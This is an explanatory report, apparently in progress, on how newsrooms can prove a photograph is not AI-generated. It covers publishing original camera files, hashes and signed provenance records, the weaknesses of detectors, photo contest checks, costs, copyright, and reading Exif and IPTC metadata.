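# Publishing original files and provenance records to show that news photographs are not AI-generated

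## From camera file to web page: the background

A news photograph exists in several versions. The camera saves one, a picture editor produces another, an agency sends a third to its subscribers, and the outlet's web software makes the small copy that readers see. Usually only the small copy is public. This hardly mattered for most of the web's history, because making a convincing fake photograph took skill and time. Image generators can now make pictures as large and plausible as the small copy within minutes, and a reader who doubts a news photograph has little besides that copy to judge it by.

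Two remedies have drawn attention: outlets can publish the original file beside the edited picture, and cameras and editing programs can attach signed records of a file's provenance (what made it, when, and what anyone did to it afterwards). To judge either remedy, it helps to know what normally happens to a photograph between the camera and the page.

### The path of one photograph

Suppose a photographer covers a demonstration with a 45-megapixel camera, such as Nikon's Z9. The sensor is a grid of light-sensitive cells, 8,256 across and 5,504 down. Each cell sits behind a red, green or blue filter, so it measures the brightness of only one colour. A raw file stores these measurements with little processing, typically using 14 bits per cell, enough for 16,384 levels of brightness. To turn them into a picture, software must first estimate the two missing colours at every point from the neighbouring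 cells.

The camera can also do this work itself and save a JPEG, the ordinary compressed format for photographs. Its processor fills in the colours, adjusts contrast and sharpness, reduces each colour to 256 levels and discards fine detail that people barely notice. Photographers on deadline often send the JPEG because it is smaller and ready to use. "Original file" covers either the raw data or the camera's own JPEG, provided it is full size and uncropped.

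An editor on the picture desk then crops out an empty strip of pavement, straightens the horizon and lightens the shadows. Newsrooms generally accept such adjustments but forbid adding or removing things in the scene. Someone adds a caption, a credit and a copyright line, and the agency sends out a JPEG of the finished picture, often smaller than the original. The outlet's content management system (CMS), the software that runs its website, shrinks and compresses the picture again to fit the page.

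That final shrinking costs most of the data. With a web copy of 1,200 × 800 pixels, the arithmetic is:

- original: 8,256 × 5,504 = 45,441,024 pixels
- web copy: 1,200 × 800 = 960,000 pixels
- share kept: 960,000 ÷ 45,441,024 ≈ 2.1%

Each pixel on the page represents about 47 in the original. Lettering on a distant banner that is 40 pixels tall and easily legible in the camera's file shrinks to about 6 pixels. If the editor had first cropped the photo to the middle half of its width and height, three-quarters of the scene would be missing too, including anyone standing just outside the crop.

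The information stored alongside the pixels, such as the time, the camera model and the photographer's name, usually disappears as well. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a report from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), describes a news organisation that tried to keep signed provenance records attached to its photographs. The software that took in the files deleted the records until the organisation persuaded the vendor to fix it. The records now survive inside the newsroom but are still lost before publication, because the vendor of its content management system (CMS) does not support them. This is one newsroom's experience, but the report suggests that most CMS vendors would have to change their systems to preserve these records.

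### What image generators changed

The reader therefore receives about a million pixels with no camera data, which is easy to imitate. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Image generation*, customers can request any picture of between 655,360 and 8,294,400 pixels, as long as neither side exceeds 3,840 pixels, both sides are multiples of 16 and the shape is not too elongated. A customer can therefore generate an image at 1,200 × 800 pixels, exactly the size of the news photograph. The 45-megapixel original is more than five times the limit. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* includes a sample prompt for a candid photograph of an elderly sailor on a fishing boat, with visible pores, worn materials and film grain. OpenAI estimates that one picture costs about 2.5 cents.

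The size limit is weak protection by itself, since anyone can enlarge a generated picture with ordinary software. Generators have also changed in other ways. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews what the makers of current generators say their products can do. Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to fourteen reference images and keeps five people looking the same from one picture to the next, so a forger can produce several views of an invented event that seem to corroborate one another. Other generators look up real places on the web, so a fake scene can include an accurate street sign. Editing by conversation lets a forger fix a strange hand or a garbled word without changing the rest of the picture.

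How well people and software tell real photographs from AI-generated ones depends heavily on the pictures. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,667 adults were right 85% of the time about face portraits of 512 × 512 pixels, where the fakes came from generators of mid-2025. People in their twenties were right about 88% of the time, and people in their sixties 66%. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested 136 people with newer generators and the kind of photograph people submit in disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food. Each picture was 280 to 450 pixels high with no way to zoom, which is close to how a web page presents one. Participants scored 64.8% overall, and against the two strongest generators they caught 48.5% and 51.0% of the fakes, no better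 than guessing. Software sometimes does better. The two best AI models that Kim and colleagues tested in July 2026 averaged about 92% on the portraits, although one of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, called 22.7% of the real photographs AI-generated in the main run. The four AI models in Tan and colleagues' test never misjudged a real photograph, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the fakes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested six tools on about 21,700 images from the social network X and found that they were at most 70% accurate. The tools wrongly flagged between 15% and 31% of the real photographs, and all of them caught a smaller share of the fakes from late 2025 than of those from early 2023.

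### Metadata, hashes, signatures and certificates

Metadata is information about a file that is stored with the file. Most photo metadata is either Exif, which the camera writes, or IPTC fields, which the newsroom adds. For example, Exif can record that the shutter opened at 14:03:27 for 1/500 of a second. Ordinary metadata is unprotected, and anyone can rewrite it with free software.

A hash is a short code that a program computes from an entire file. The same file always gives the same code, and in practice any change gives a different one. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash of the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3; with a full stop added at the end, it begins ef537f25. Adam Rose of the Starling Lab, a research programme on data integrity, explained the idea for journalists at Poynter (2026), a nonprofit that supports journalism. The code is often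 64 characters long, and nobody can rebuild the photograph from it, so a photographer can publish the hash and keep the picture private. People have printed hashes in the classified advertisements of *The New York Times* since at least 1995; whoever later produces the matching file can show that it existed when the advertisement ran. Even brightening one face changes the hash, so the hash of a camera's original will never match that of the cropped and shrunken copy on a news page, however honest the editing.

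Matching hashes show that two files are identical. A digital signature also shows who vouches for a file. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. To sign a photograph, the signer's software computes its hash and combines it with the secret key to make a code. To check the signature, a reader's software computes the photograph's hash again and uses the public key to test it against the code. If someone removes a person from a picture after an agency signs it, the check fails.

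This still leaves the problem of knowing whose public key it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by an organisation that others trust, that a key belongs to a certain holder. Web browsers rely on one whenever they open a secure page, for example to confirm that a key belongs to a bank's web address. Microsoft notes that signed photographs use the same certificate format, X.509, at least under the standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). That standard sets out how to attach a signed record of origin and edits to a picture. These records are publicly called Content Credentials.

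### Origin, alteration and caption

Arguments about a doubtful picture often confuse three questions: where the file came from, whether anyone altered it, and whether it shows what the caption says. Rose's article includes two cases from early 2026 that illustrate the first two questions. When Donald Trump posted a photograph of Nicolás Maduro in handcuffs, journalists had to ask whether a camera had taken it at all, and *The New York Times* got little help from AI detection tools. The same month, the White House shared a picture of a protester arrested in Minneapolis. The arrest was real, but someone had digitally added tears and darkened her skin.

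A photograph can be authentic and still have a false caption. Schellmann and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a missile remnant outside a school in Israel. Even if a camera took it and nobody altered it, the fragment could have come from something other than an Iranian missile. Reporters at *The New York Times* asked weapons experts to settle that question, which no data in the file could have answered.

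Princeton CITP's *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026) distinguishes authentication from verification and states that "one does not substitute for the other". Authentication deals only with an item's provenance, which includes its origin and any alterations. Verification is checking whether the content shows what people claim it shows.

Chrysidis and colleagues sorted about 66,000 image posts that X users had flagged as misleading. In 60.2% of them the picture was a real photograph with a false caption, in 23.3% someone had edited it, and in 16.3% it was AI-generated. The researchers sorted the posts by keyword and with an AI model, and the labels agreed with hand checks of a sample 91% to 95% of the time. The broad split is therefore probably sound, at least for posts that draw complaints on X. Even a perfect record of each picture's origin and edits would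 not directly rebut about three-fifths of these posts. It would sometimes help indirectly, because a capture date can show that a photograph captioned as yesterday's is five years old, if somebody finds the original.

### Detecting fakes and marking real pictures

Detection and provenance are opposite approaches to determining whether a picture is AI-generated. A detector examines the pixels and estimates how likely it is that a generator made them. Its advantage is that it needs nobody's cooperation, so it can examine any picture from any source.

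These traces are fragile. Pandey (2026) studied one of the clearer ones in *Déjà VAE*. Many generators compose a picture in compressed form and then expand it into pixels with an autoencoder. A generated picture hardly changes when it is run through the same autoencoder again, whereas a real photograph changes more. A test based on this difference caught 94% to 100% of images from four versions of Stable Diffusion when it used the generator's exact autoencoder, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. With a nearly identical autoencoder, it caught 7% to 42%. Detectors that Pandey trained on the same trace lost 19 to 27 points after a mild blur, or after a single resize and JPEG re-save, which a CMS applies to every picture.

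False alarms are the bigger problem for a newsroom defending a real photograph. GPT-5-mini, the most accurate tool in Chrysidis and colleagues' test, caught 55% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 15% of the real pictures. If 100 of 1,000 disputed photographs were fake, it would flag 55 fakes and about 135 real pictures, so about seven in ten flagged pictures would be real. The one-in-ten share of fakes is an assumption, and the proportion of false alarms would fall if fakes were more common, but an editor could hardly publish such a result as proof. Reporters at the workshop behind the Princeton report similarly complained that neither they nor their readers know how to use a detection tool's 70% confidence rating.

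Labels on AI output miss forgers, the people who matter most. As *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a paper on combining detectors, observes, such signals cover only the generators whose makers take part, and a forger can pick another generator or strip the label off. The publisher of a real photograph, however, wants people to believe the picture and so has good reason to supply evidence. Rose concludes that "we must label what's real." Microsoft researchers Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) similarly prioritized "certifying reality itself" in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, according to Redmondmag's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI Generated Media* (2026), while warning that no single technology is reliable alone.

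Rose expects that once provenance records are normal, audiences will be sceptical of photographs without them. That would be unfair to a freelancer with an old camera, or to a photographer who chooses a camera that leaves no record because a hostile government might trace one. For now, most real photographs have no signed record, so the lack of one does not show whether a photograph is real.

One reason to mark real pictures is the liar's dividend, a harm that detectors do little to repair. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term for the advantage a person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake once convincing fakes are common. The denial takes almost no effort. After federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026, video emerged of an earlier encounter between Pretti and federal officers, and replies on social media insisted that it was AI-generated.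 Many of those people may have believed this, but even sincere doubt helps whoever benefits from having the evidence dismissed. A newsroom that has published only a small copy with no provenance record has little besides its reputation to support the picture, and a detector that wrongly flags the picture makes things worse.

Reputation may count for more than this suggests. Habgood-Coote (2023) argues in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* that faked photographs are nothing new, and that trust in photography survived them because it depended on professions that treat manipulation as misconduct and punish it, not on manipulation being hard. On this view, enthusiasm for technical fixes distracts from maintaining those norms. That seems right for readers on a newspaper's own website, but it is less reassuring once a picture circulates elsewhere. In a social media feed, an agency photograph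 and a generated one can look the same, and the norms help readers only if they can tell which picture came from people who follow them.

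## Publishing the original file beside the edited picture

Under the proposal, a news outlet that publishes a photograph as a record of an event also publishes the original file, with the camera's data still in it, and tells readers that the edited picture came from that file. The edited picture stays where it was on the page. The proposal doesn't cover maps, drawings or stock illustrations, since nobody offers them as evidence.

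Various people have proposed this idea in essays, blog posts and comment threads, mostly in partial form, and their versions differ considerably in what readers would see.

### Versions of the proposal

The mildest version is to leave the camera's data in the published picture file. Brandur argues for this in *Stop stripping EXIF*, asking site owners to remove only sensitive entries, such as GPS coordinates or a serial number, which free software can delete one at a time. Brandur suspects that most sites remove the rest out of unthinking habit, and concedes that most people will never know the data is there.

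Newsrooms could also display a picture's data to readers. In *The press adopts a new level of transparency around images*, a prediction for 2024, University of Oslo researcher Grut noted that readers usually get a tiny caption with perhaps a name and a word such as "illustration". Grut wanted outlets to display extensive data about each picture, as photo-sharing sites like Flickr do, and to build support for this into their publishing software. This would tell readers more about the picture, but it wouldn't show them what the editor cropped out.

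David Wells gives the clearest statement of the fuller idea, in an essay sketched in May 2024 and published later. Every published picture, video or recording would carry a link to the raw, unedited source and a log of every edit. Wells sketches a record with four entries:

- the device that captured the material, with its make, model and software version
- a permanent address for the unedited source
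- a permanent address for the edit log, with times and the programs used
- the people or organisations behind it, which is optional because some reporting has to stay anonymous

Wells suggests a law requiring media companies to link to their full source material, perhaps only in political coverage, or failing that, a few companies willing to go first. By the time the essay appeared, several camera makers were signing photographs at capture and the C2PA standard could record edits, but Wells found that the link to the raw source still did not exist. Whoever runs the server can replace the file at an ordinary web address, but storing the file's hash next to the address would expose the swap.

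A participant in *AI edited vs AI generated images*, a discussion on the forum of the wildlife-recording site iNaturalist, wanted anyone who posts an AI-edited picture to post the unaltered one with it, because AI editing introduces false structures even when it is used only to add colour. That rule applies only above a certain level of editing, so it depends on people admitting what they did. A commenter on Fstoppers' *Photojournalism Can't Fight AI Disinformation Alone* would go further and distribute only the original, with the crop and exposure changes included as instructions for each reader's phone to apply. Editing programs such as Adobe Lightroom already work like this internally. This approach would remove the gap between the original and the published copy, but every reader would have to download the whole file and could see anything that had been cropped out.

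All of these versions require the original file, which a newsroom may not have. According to Simon, in *Reuters and Canon Deploy Verifiable Photo Newswire*, the picture system in a 2023 trial at Reuters overwrote the picture and its data with each save, so nobody could go back to what the photographer had taken. Uploading alone changed the file, because the software rewrote the camera's data in another format. A newsroom that wants to publish originals therefore has to copy them before they reach such a system.

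A newsroom also has to decide which file counts as the original. In 2015 Reuters stopped accepting pictures processed from raw files, a step that The Verge Today's *Reuters raw photos ban worldwide* (2015) called drastic, since raw files record more of the scene's range of brightness. For an agency with that rule, the original is the camera's JPEG, which the camera's software has already processed. Phones process pictures more heavily. Wendy Grossman recalls in the column net.wars that Californians who photographed their smoke-filled orange sky in 2020 got original files showing a grey one, because their phones had corrected the colour.

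### Comparing a picture with an earlier copy

Most obviously, publishing the original shows readers what the crop left out. This matters because people often accuse photographers of framing a scene to mislead, which doesn't require AI. Trusting News' *Use viral photos as a chance to explain visuals* describes how, during the coronavirus pandemic, rumours spread that journalists had altered photographs of reopened Florida beaches. Vic Micolucci, a reporter at the Jacksonville station WJXT, replied by posting several pictures and explaining how angle, camera and lens made them differ. An uncropped original would have answered only part of that accusation, because a long lens makes a scattered crowd look packed in the original too. Showing this effect takes a second picture from another position.

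Publishing an original also lets anyone check later copies against it. In January 2026, for example, officers arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest at a church in St Paul, Minnesota. Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, posted a photograph of the arrest on X, unaltered except for a blur over an agent's face. The White House then posted the same photograph with the AI changes described earlier, the added tears and darkened skin. When the changes were exposed, a White House spokesman answered that "the memes will continue." Fstoppers points out that they were easy to expose because anyone could compare the two posts. Both came from the same administration, so its supporters could hardly call the earlier one a hostile forgery.

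The comparison worked because both pictures had the same framing, so every difference in the face was an edit. Reporters didn't need a 45-megapixel file or any camera data, because Noem's ordinary social media post was enough. A modest uncropped copy, published early, may therefore provide much of the evidence that people expect from the full original. But reporters were lucky to have Noem's copy. If only the White House had posted the picture, they would have had a suspicious image and nothing to compare it with.

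When the original file is missing, other people's photographs can sometimes serve as the reference. In September 2026 Donald Trump shared a picture of Xi Jinping's arrival in Washington that appeared to have AI alterations. AFP's *Trump's photo of Xi greeting carries signs of AI* compared it with live footage and news agencies' photographs of the ceremony, in which Trump grimaced as a bomber flew overhead. Dozens of cameras cover a state arrival, but most news photographs have no others to compare them with, so the photographer's own file is the only reference.

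Kensington Palace released a photograph of the Princess of Wales with her children in March 2024, when rumours about her absence from public life were already spreading. The Associated Press (AP) and other agencies distributed it, then withdrew it the same day, in what agencies call a kill order, after finding signs of editing. The palace never released an unedited version. Grossman argues that doing so could have prevented many of the conspiracy theories.

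That is plausible, but nobody can test it. The picture also looked like a composite, which has no single original, so the palace would have had to publish several frames of a family with young children and explain how it combined them. Some people would still have doubted it, because the rumours were about her health before they were about the sleeve in the picture.

Readers most lacked a way to judge how serious the editing was. An article in The Conversation stresses that the agencies withdrew the picture because it fell short of their strict limits, which didn't mean it was AI-generated or fake. Those limits also vary between agencies. AP, for example, bans even the removal of red eye, which Getty Images permits. With the original frames, readers could have seen whether someone had tidied a hand or invented a person, without knowing any agency's rules. Trusting News criticised outlets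 that took the picture down without explanation, and recommends a public photo-editing policy, linked from the caption. Such a policy would also be useful beside an original, because readers who notice that the published sky is darker need to know whether that is normal.

### Photo contests that demand the camera's file

World Press Photo, the best-known photojournalism contest, has the longest run of published figures from systematic checks of original files. It began requiring entrants in the second-to-last round to submit their originals in 2014, according to its *Why manipulation matters*. Judges threw out 8% of the final entries that year. David Guttenfelder, a photographer on the jury, told the British Journal of Photography he was "surprised, and more than a little bit disappointed" by the number.

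World Press Photo's *Verification process* sets out the rule for the 2026 contest. Entrants whose pictures were still in the running had to supply one of the following:

- the raw file, for which a single frame is enough
- the camera's own full-size JPEGs, in a run of at least seven frames, with three before the entered picture and three after it
- for phones, the unedited photograph emailed straight from the device, again in a run of seven
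- for film, an unprocessed scan of the negative and a contact sheet showing seven frames

The contest doesn't explain why photographers must submit other files with a JPEG but not with a raw file. The reason is probably that editing programs normally leave raw files untouched and save changes separately, while anyone can alter a JPEG and save it again. Two independent analysts then compare each original with the entry. The contest eliminates photographers who send no originals.

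World Press Photo's *The 2016 Photo Contest* (2016) and *Technical Report 2018 Photo Contest* (2018) give the results for three years. "Content" means adding, moving or removing something in the frame, and "tone or colour" means darkening or lightening an area until things in it disappear, or shifting colours far from the original.

| Contest | Entries checked | Excluded for content | Excluded for tone or colour | Share excluded |
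|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 100 | 12 | 8 | 20% |
| 2016 | 174 | 7 | 26 | 19% |
| 2018 | 159 | 20 | 4 | 15% |

The counts vary a little between accounts. For 2015, the contest's media coordinator told iMediaEthics (*World Press Photo Entries*, 2015) that the organisers had asked for files for 92 entries and rejected 22%. TIME's *World Press Photo Finds Fewer Manipulated Entries in This Year’s Photojournalism Contest* (2016) put the 2016 share at 16%, which is roughly the share left after excluding the four entries with shifted colours. Across these accounts, checkers who had the original files rejected roughly one in seven to one in five of the photographs that reached the last rounds.

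That happened after the rule was public and the organisers had promoted videos explaining it. In 2015 so many sports stories were excluded that the jury gave two prizes in that category instead of three, TIME reported. So a requirement to produce the original does not by itself stop photographers from altering pictures. Most of the alterations were small. In 2016 the cloning cases involved details such as marks on a body, spots of reflected light and shadows, and some photographers said they had sent in a file prepared for another purpose. The darkening cases needed judgment as well as software, and at least five of the seven jurors had to vote for each exclusion.

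These percentages don't carry over to daily news, because photographers polish contest entries, while a picture on deadline may get two minutes of work. But originals are easy to obtain from the people who took the photographs, in news as in contests. In 2016, 99% of the photographers asked for files supplied them. The checking is also small in scale. The 2026 contest drew 57,376 images from 3,747 photographers, according to PetaPixel's *Over 70 Powerful Winners From the 2026 World Press Photo Contest* (2026), but the organisers check only entries that reach the later rounds, and in 2018 they asked just 304 photographers for originals.

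The public also never sees the comparison, so readers have to trust the analysts. That is reasonable with an established contest, but it is harder to ask of someone who already thinks the press is lying. The comparison looks for differences between two files, so it would miss a forged original that matched a forged entry. The contest's separate fact-checkers, who confirm details such as the place, the date and the people named in the caption, would have to catch the forgery.

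### What a forger would have to supply

A full-size original contains physical traces that the web copy has lost. The simplest is random noise. Light arrives unevenly, so a sensor cell that should collect 10,000 photons will typically be off by about the square root of that number, which is 100, or 1%. Shrinking a picture from 45 megapixels to one averages about 47 neighbouring cells into each pixel, which divides this variation by the square root of 47, to roughly 0.15%. That is smaller than one step on the JPEG's 256-level scale, so the noise almost disappears.

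A camera's sensor also leaves the same faint pattern in every picture, because some of its cells are slightly more sensitive than others. To recover the pattern, a forensic analyst collects several dozen photographs from one camera, subtracts from each a smoothed copy of itself, and averages what is left, which cancels the random noise. The analyst can then check whether a disputed file contains the pattern. If a photographer routinely published originals, outsiders could run the same test to check whether a new picture came from the photographer's usual camera.

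Large size alone is weak evidence that a picture is not AI-generated, since a forger can enlarge a generated picture with software that invents plausible detail. World Press Photo's *What counts as manipulation* bans AI enlargers such as Topaz Photo AI for that reason, though it allows limited noise reduction. With current generators, visible pores and film grain also prove little.

Noise is a better obstacle, but only to forgers who don't know about it. A forger can add random noise of the right strength with a few lines of code. Copying a particular camera's fixed pattern takes more work and requires genuine pictures from that camera. Publishing hundreds of full-size originals therefore partly undermines the proposal, because it gives forgers the pictures they need to estimate the pattern. An analyst who finds the pictures the forger used can sometimes expose the copying, because traces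 of their random noise are copied along with the pattern. This takes a lot of work and won't happen in the first hours of a dispute.

To supply a fake raw file, a forger has to take the finished picture, undo the contrast adjustment, discard two of the three colour values at every point and write the result in the camera maker's format. This takes skill but no secret information. Anyone can rewrite the camera's Exif data, and a forger can avoid these steps altogether by using a real camera to photograph the picture on a very good screen or print.

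Neighbouring frames seem to be the hardest requirement for a forger to meet. A camera such as the Z9 can take 20 raw frames a second, so a news picture and the three frames on either side of it may each be a twentieth of a second apart. Across all seven, people have to move consistently, flags and smoke have to change plausibly, and whatever a moving arm uncovers has to match what was visible in earlier frames. Generators are getting better at this, and video generators are designed to produce consecutive frames. But a forger would still have to make seven large images without any contradictions, because a sceptic could expose the forgery by finding one.

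The tests described earlier used small pictures. People and software would probably both do better with a complete original, and better still with seven consecutive originals, but that wouldn't help an editor in an argument over whether a photograph is real.

Publishing the original reveals the crop and exposes altered copies of a real photograph, whatever generators can do. It now helps prove that a camera was there only because a forger has to manufacture files that a photographer already has. That extra work still stops casual fakes, which are most of them, but it won't stop an intelligence service.

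### Five ways to release it

A public download lets outsiders check the most. They can examine the whole frame, run their own tests and keep a copy, so the outlet can't quietly replace the file later. But the outlet also can't recall the file if it turns out to identify someone it shouldn't, and it gives away a picture it might have sold.

Most readers will never open a 20-megabyte file, so a button on the page that switches between the edited and the uncropped picture would suit them better. Kotok's *Here's how to trust online photos, really* shows something close to this: a news photograph of Senator Elizabeth Warren among reporters, opened in Adobe's page for inspecting Content Credentials. The edited picture is at the top and the picture as shot is below it, next to a list recording that Kotok cropped it and raised the contrast. A reader can judge the editing at a glance. If the page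 loads only a reduced version of the original, the reader can't test noise or camera data, but the outlet doesn't give away a file it could sell. The main expense is changing the publishing software.

Releasing the original file only when somebody asks takes almost no work on an ordinary day. This worked tolerably for Ro Khanna, a member of the US Congress, who posted a photograph in November 2026 of himself watching a football game with his father. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) explains that the picture carried an invisible OpenAI watermark, which Khanna said came from using AI to blur some family photos. A day later he posted a version with those photos blocked out instead, and OpenAI's checking tool found no watermark in it. But a day is a long time on social media, and readers depend entirely on the publisher's willingness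 to release the file. Ning Xu won a Nikon microscopy video contest in 2026 but lost the title over the use of AI. In TechSpot's *Nikon photography contest winner loses title* (2026), some scientists who were told of the case said that sharing the raw video could have removed the doubts. A refusal is hard to interpret, because the outlet might be protecting a source or hiding a fake.

An outlet can improve on this by publishing the original's hash with the picture and holding the file back. Readers can't check anything at first, but if the file comes out later, anyone can confirm that it is the one the outlet had when it published the picture. Nobody can then accuse the outlet of making an original to fit the dispute. The hash doesn't show that the file is genuine, since a forger can hash a fake just as easily. At 64 characters each, the hashes for 200 pictures a day take up less than 5 megabytes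 a year, but the newsroom has to compute them before its software changes the files.

The last option is to deposit the file with an independent archive. In the Reuters trial, Violeta Santos Moura photographed the war in eastern Ukraine in March and April 2023 with a prototype Canon camera that signed each picture. As each file reached the newsroom, a server run by the Starling Lab copied it and checked the signature. The lab encrypted the originals, stored them on several independent networks and registered them on public ledgers, which established the date. Only two photographs and their records became public, because of the danger to people in a war zone. Readers can check the files the archive opens, and for the rest they have the archive's assurance as well as the news agency's. The archive needs staff, rules about who gets access and a safe place for the encryption keys, because the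 pictures can't be opened without them. Poynter mentions that historians have secured testimonies from 60,000 genocide survivors with related techniques, so the approach can handle large collections.

For everyday use, the button and the hash together seem the best compromise. The button shows readers the uncropped scene immediately, and the hash lets the outlet release the full file later and show that it wasn't made up in the meantime. A full download makes most sense for the few pictures that people are likely to dispute.

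### Storage, downloads and staff time

Suppose an outlet publishes 200 pictures a day and each original is a 20-megabyte camera JPEG. Suppose also storage costs 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month and downloads cost 9 cents per gigabyte, about what large cloud companies have charged in recent years.

- storage: 200 × 20 MB × 365 = 1.46 million MB, or about 1.5 terabytes a year
- cost of keeping one year's files: 1,460 GB × $0.023 ≈ $34 a month, or about $400 a year
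- 10,000 downloads of one file: 10,000 × 20 MB = 200 GB, or $18

Raw files would take several times as much storage. An uncompressed raw file from a 45-megapixel camera is about 80 megabytes, so a business that publishes 200 pictures a day would need 5.8 terabytes a year. Keeping seven JPEG frames for every picture would take about 10 terabytes a year. Either would still be a small expense for a business publishing that many pictures.

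Traffic becomes expensive only if the page sends the original to everyone. Sending it to a million readers would use 20 terabytes, cost $1,800 for a single picture, and frustrate people on slow phones. This is the practical objection to the Fstoppers commenter's plan of distributing only the original. If the file loads only on request and one reader in a hundred asks for it, the outlet serves 10,000 downloads for $18.

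Staff time costs far more than storage. Somebody has to find each original, match it to the edited picture and check for anything that could put a person at risk. At two minutes a picture, 200 pictures take 6 hours and 40 minutes a day. At an assumed $40 an hour, that is about $97,000 a year. An outlet could reduce this cost by automating the matching, or by publishing originals only for news events and leaving out food, fashion and portraits.

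### Copyright, licence income and agency contracts

A published original is still under copyright, but publishing it makes infringement much easier. Photographers sell the full-size, uncropped file for magazine covers, books and prints. One contributor to *Limit JPEGs to maybe full HD resolution*, a discussion among photographers, releases 800 × 600 copies under a free licence and handles requests for larger files separately. Publishing originals would conflict directly with this sensible way to make a living from pictures.

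If an outlet resells two pictures a day at $150 each, it earns $109,500 a year. If it lost one sale in five because the originals were free, it would lose $21,900 a year, more than fifty times the storage bill. The real figure could be much smaller, since a magazine that needs a clear licence will probably still pay, or larger for an agency that depends on such sales. Publishing neighbouring frames adds to the risk, because they may be saleable pictures in their own right, and a rival could crop one to tell a different story.

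As one compromise, an outlet could publish the original at half its width and height. The resulting picture, at 4,128 × 2,752 pixels (about 11 megapixels), shows the whole scene but loses much of the fine noise. The outlet could also use a viewer that lets readers zoom in without offering a download, although a determined copier can capture the pieces and join them. It could also give full files to fact-checkers who agree not to republish them.

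An outlet often can't publish the original file because it lacks the file or the right to publish it. It normally holds the rights to its staff photographers' work, but a freelancer often keeps the copyright and may have sold the outlet only the right to print one version. Agencies usually send a finished JPEG instead of the original, under a licence that commonly forbids passing on the file by itself. If 150 of an outlet's 200 daily pictures came from agencies, it could publish originals for 50 at most. The pictures without originals would include most of those from distant wars and disasters, which attract the most suspicion.

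Wells's link suits this problem better than a file on every outlet's server. An agency could host each original once, and all its subscribers could link to the same address and hash. If an agency sent out 3,000 pictures a day at 20 megabytes each, a year's originals would take up about 22 terabytes and cost about $6,000 a year to store at the prices above. The agency's contracts would have to let subscribers publish the link, and its agreements with freelancers would have to cover showing the uncropped frame, ideally with a fee to the photographer.

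## Reading and keeping Exif and caption metadata

An outlet that publishes original files also publishes the Exif data and IPTC fields inside them. A checker can compare these with what the picture shows, unless the newsroom's software has deleted them.

### What the camera writes

Two Japanese industry bodies, JEITA and CIPA, publish the Exif standard jointly. JEITA's *Exchangeable image file format for digital still cameras* (2024) defines the fields, called tags, that cameras and phones use. A checker will mostly want these:

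- the time of the exposure, to the second or finer (the standard had no tag for the time zone until 2016, and many files still lack one)
- the make and model of the camera, and often the lens
- the shutter speed, aperture, light sensitivity (ISO) and whether the flash fired
- the serial number of the camera, and the owner's name if the owner entered it
- GPS coordinates, if the camera has a receiver or gets its position from a phone, usually with the satellites' own time
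- a thumbnail, a tiny preview that most cameras save at 160 × 120 pixels
- maker notes, a block of data in the manufacturer's private format, which may include the number of pictures the camera has taken

Manufacturers don't document their maker notes, so outsiders work out the contents by comparing files. ExifTool is the standard free program for reading metadata, and its *Version History* (2026) lists newly decoded Canon tags as late as November 2026.

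Many Exif values should match the look of the picture. For example, a runner photographed at 1/4000 of a second should be sharp. *Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) uses camera tags to train software to detect AI-generated images.

### What the newsroom adds

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC) is a standards body whose members are news agencies, publishers and software companies. The main fields in its photo metadata standard hold the creator, caption, credit line and copyright notice.

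The photographer is usually the first to fill in the caption fields. Secretan's *Who kills our metadata* describes the French photographer Olivier Jobard doing so in South Sudan in October 2017, on a laptop running off a Land Rover's battery. A template filled in the name, agency, country and copyright. Jobard then typed captions and keywords for about forty pictures and sent them to Paris.

Two of IPTC's location fields are easy to confuse. "Location Created" is where the photographer stood, and "Location Shown" is the place in the picture. IPTC's example is a mountain photographed with a long lens, possibly from across a border. A checker who finds GPS coordinates in one country and a caption about another should look at both fields before suspecting the photograph.

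Many files also contain two copies of the main fields, one in IPTC's 1991 format and one in XMP, a newer format from Adobe. Software should keep them identical. A difference may mean that a program updated only one copy, or that the text was too long for the older format, which allows about 32 characters for the creator's name.

The field called Digital Source Type declares how a picture came into being. IPTC's *Digital Source Type* (2024) lists the permitted values, including:

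- `digitalCapture`: a camera recorded a real scene
- `computationalCapture`: a device merged several frames of a real scene, as phones often do
- `humanEdits`: a person altered the picture with tools that don't use generative AI
- `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia`: someone edited the picture with generative AI
- `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`: generative AI made the picture

Some generators fill in the field automatically. IPTC reported that Meta's image generator writes `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` into its pictures. For AI-generated images, Riecks (2025), who leads IPTC's photo metadata group, also recommends leaving the creator field empty and naming the people involved as contributors. The November 2025 version of the standard added fields for the AI system, its version, the prompt and the prompt's writer (IPTC, 2025).

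### Checking a file, in order

1. Read every field. Typing `exiftool -a -G1 -s photo.jpg` prints them all, including duplicates, with the group each belongs to. The checker needs the file as the photographer sent it, because most social networks delete camera data. Lawal (2021), in *How Exif Metadata Can Help You Authenticate Doubtful Images*, a guide for fact-checkers, recommends a website called Jeffrey's Exif Viewer. ExifTool is safer for unpublished pictures, because it runs on the checker's own computer.
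2. Compare the time and place with outside evidence. The checker converts the camera's time to local time, then looks at weather records, the angle of the sun, landmarks on maps and other people's pictures of the event. Lawal also suggests a reverse image search. If it turns up a copy from three years ago, the later date in the file is wrong.
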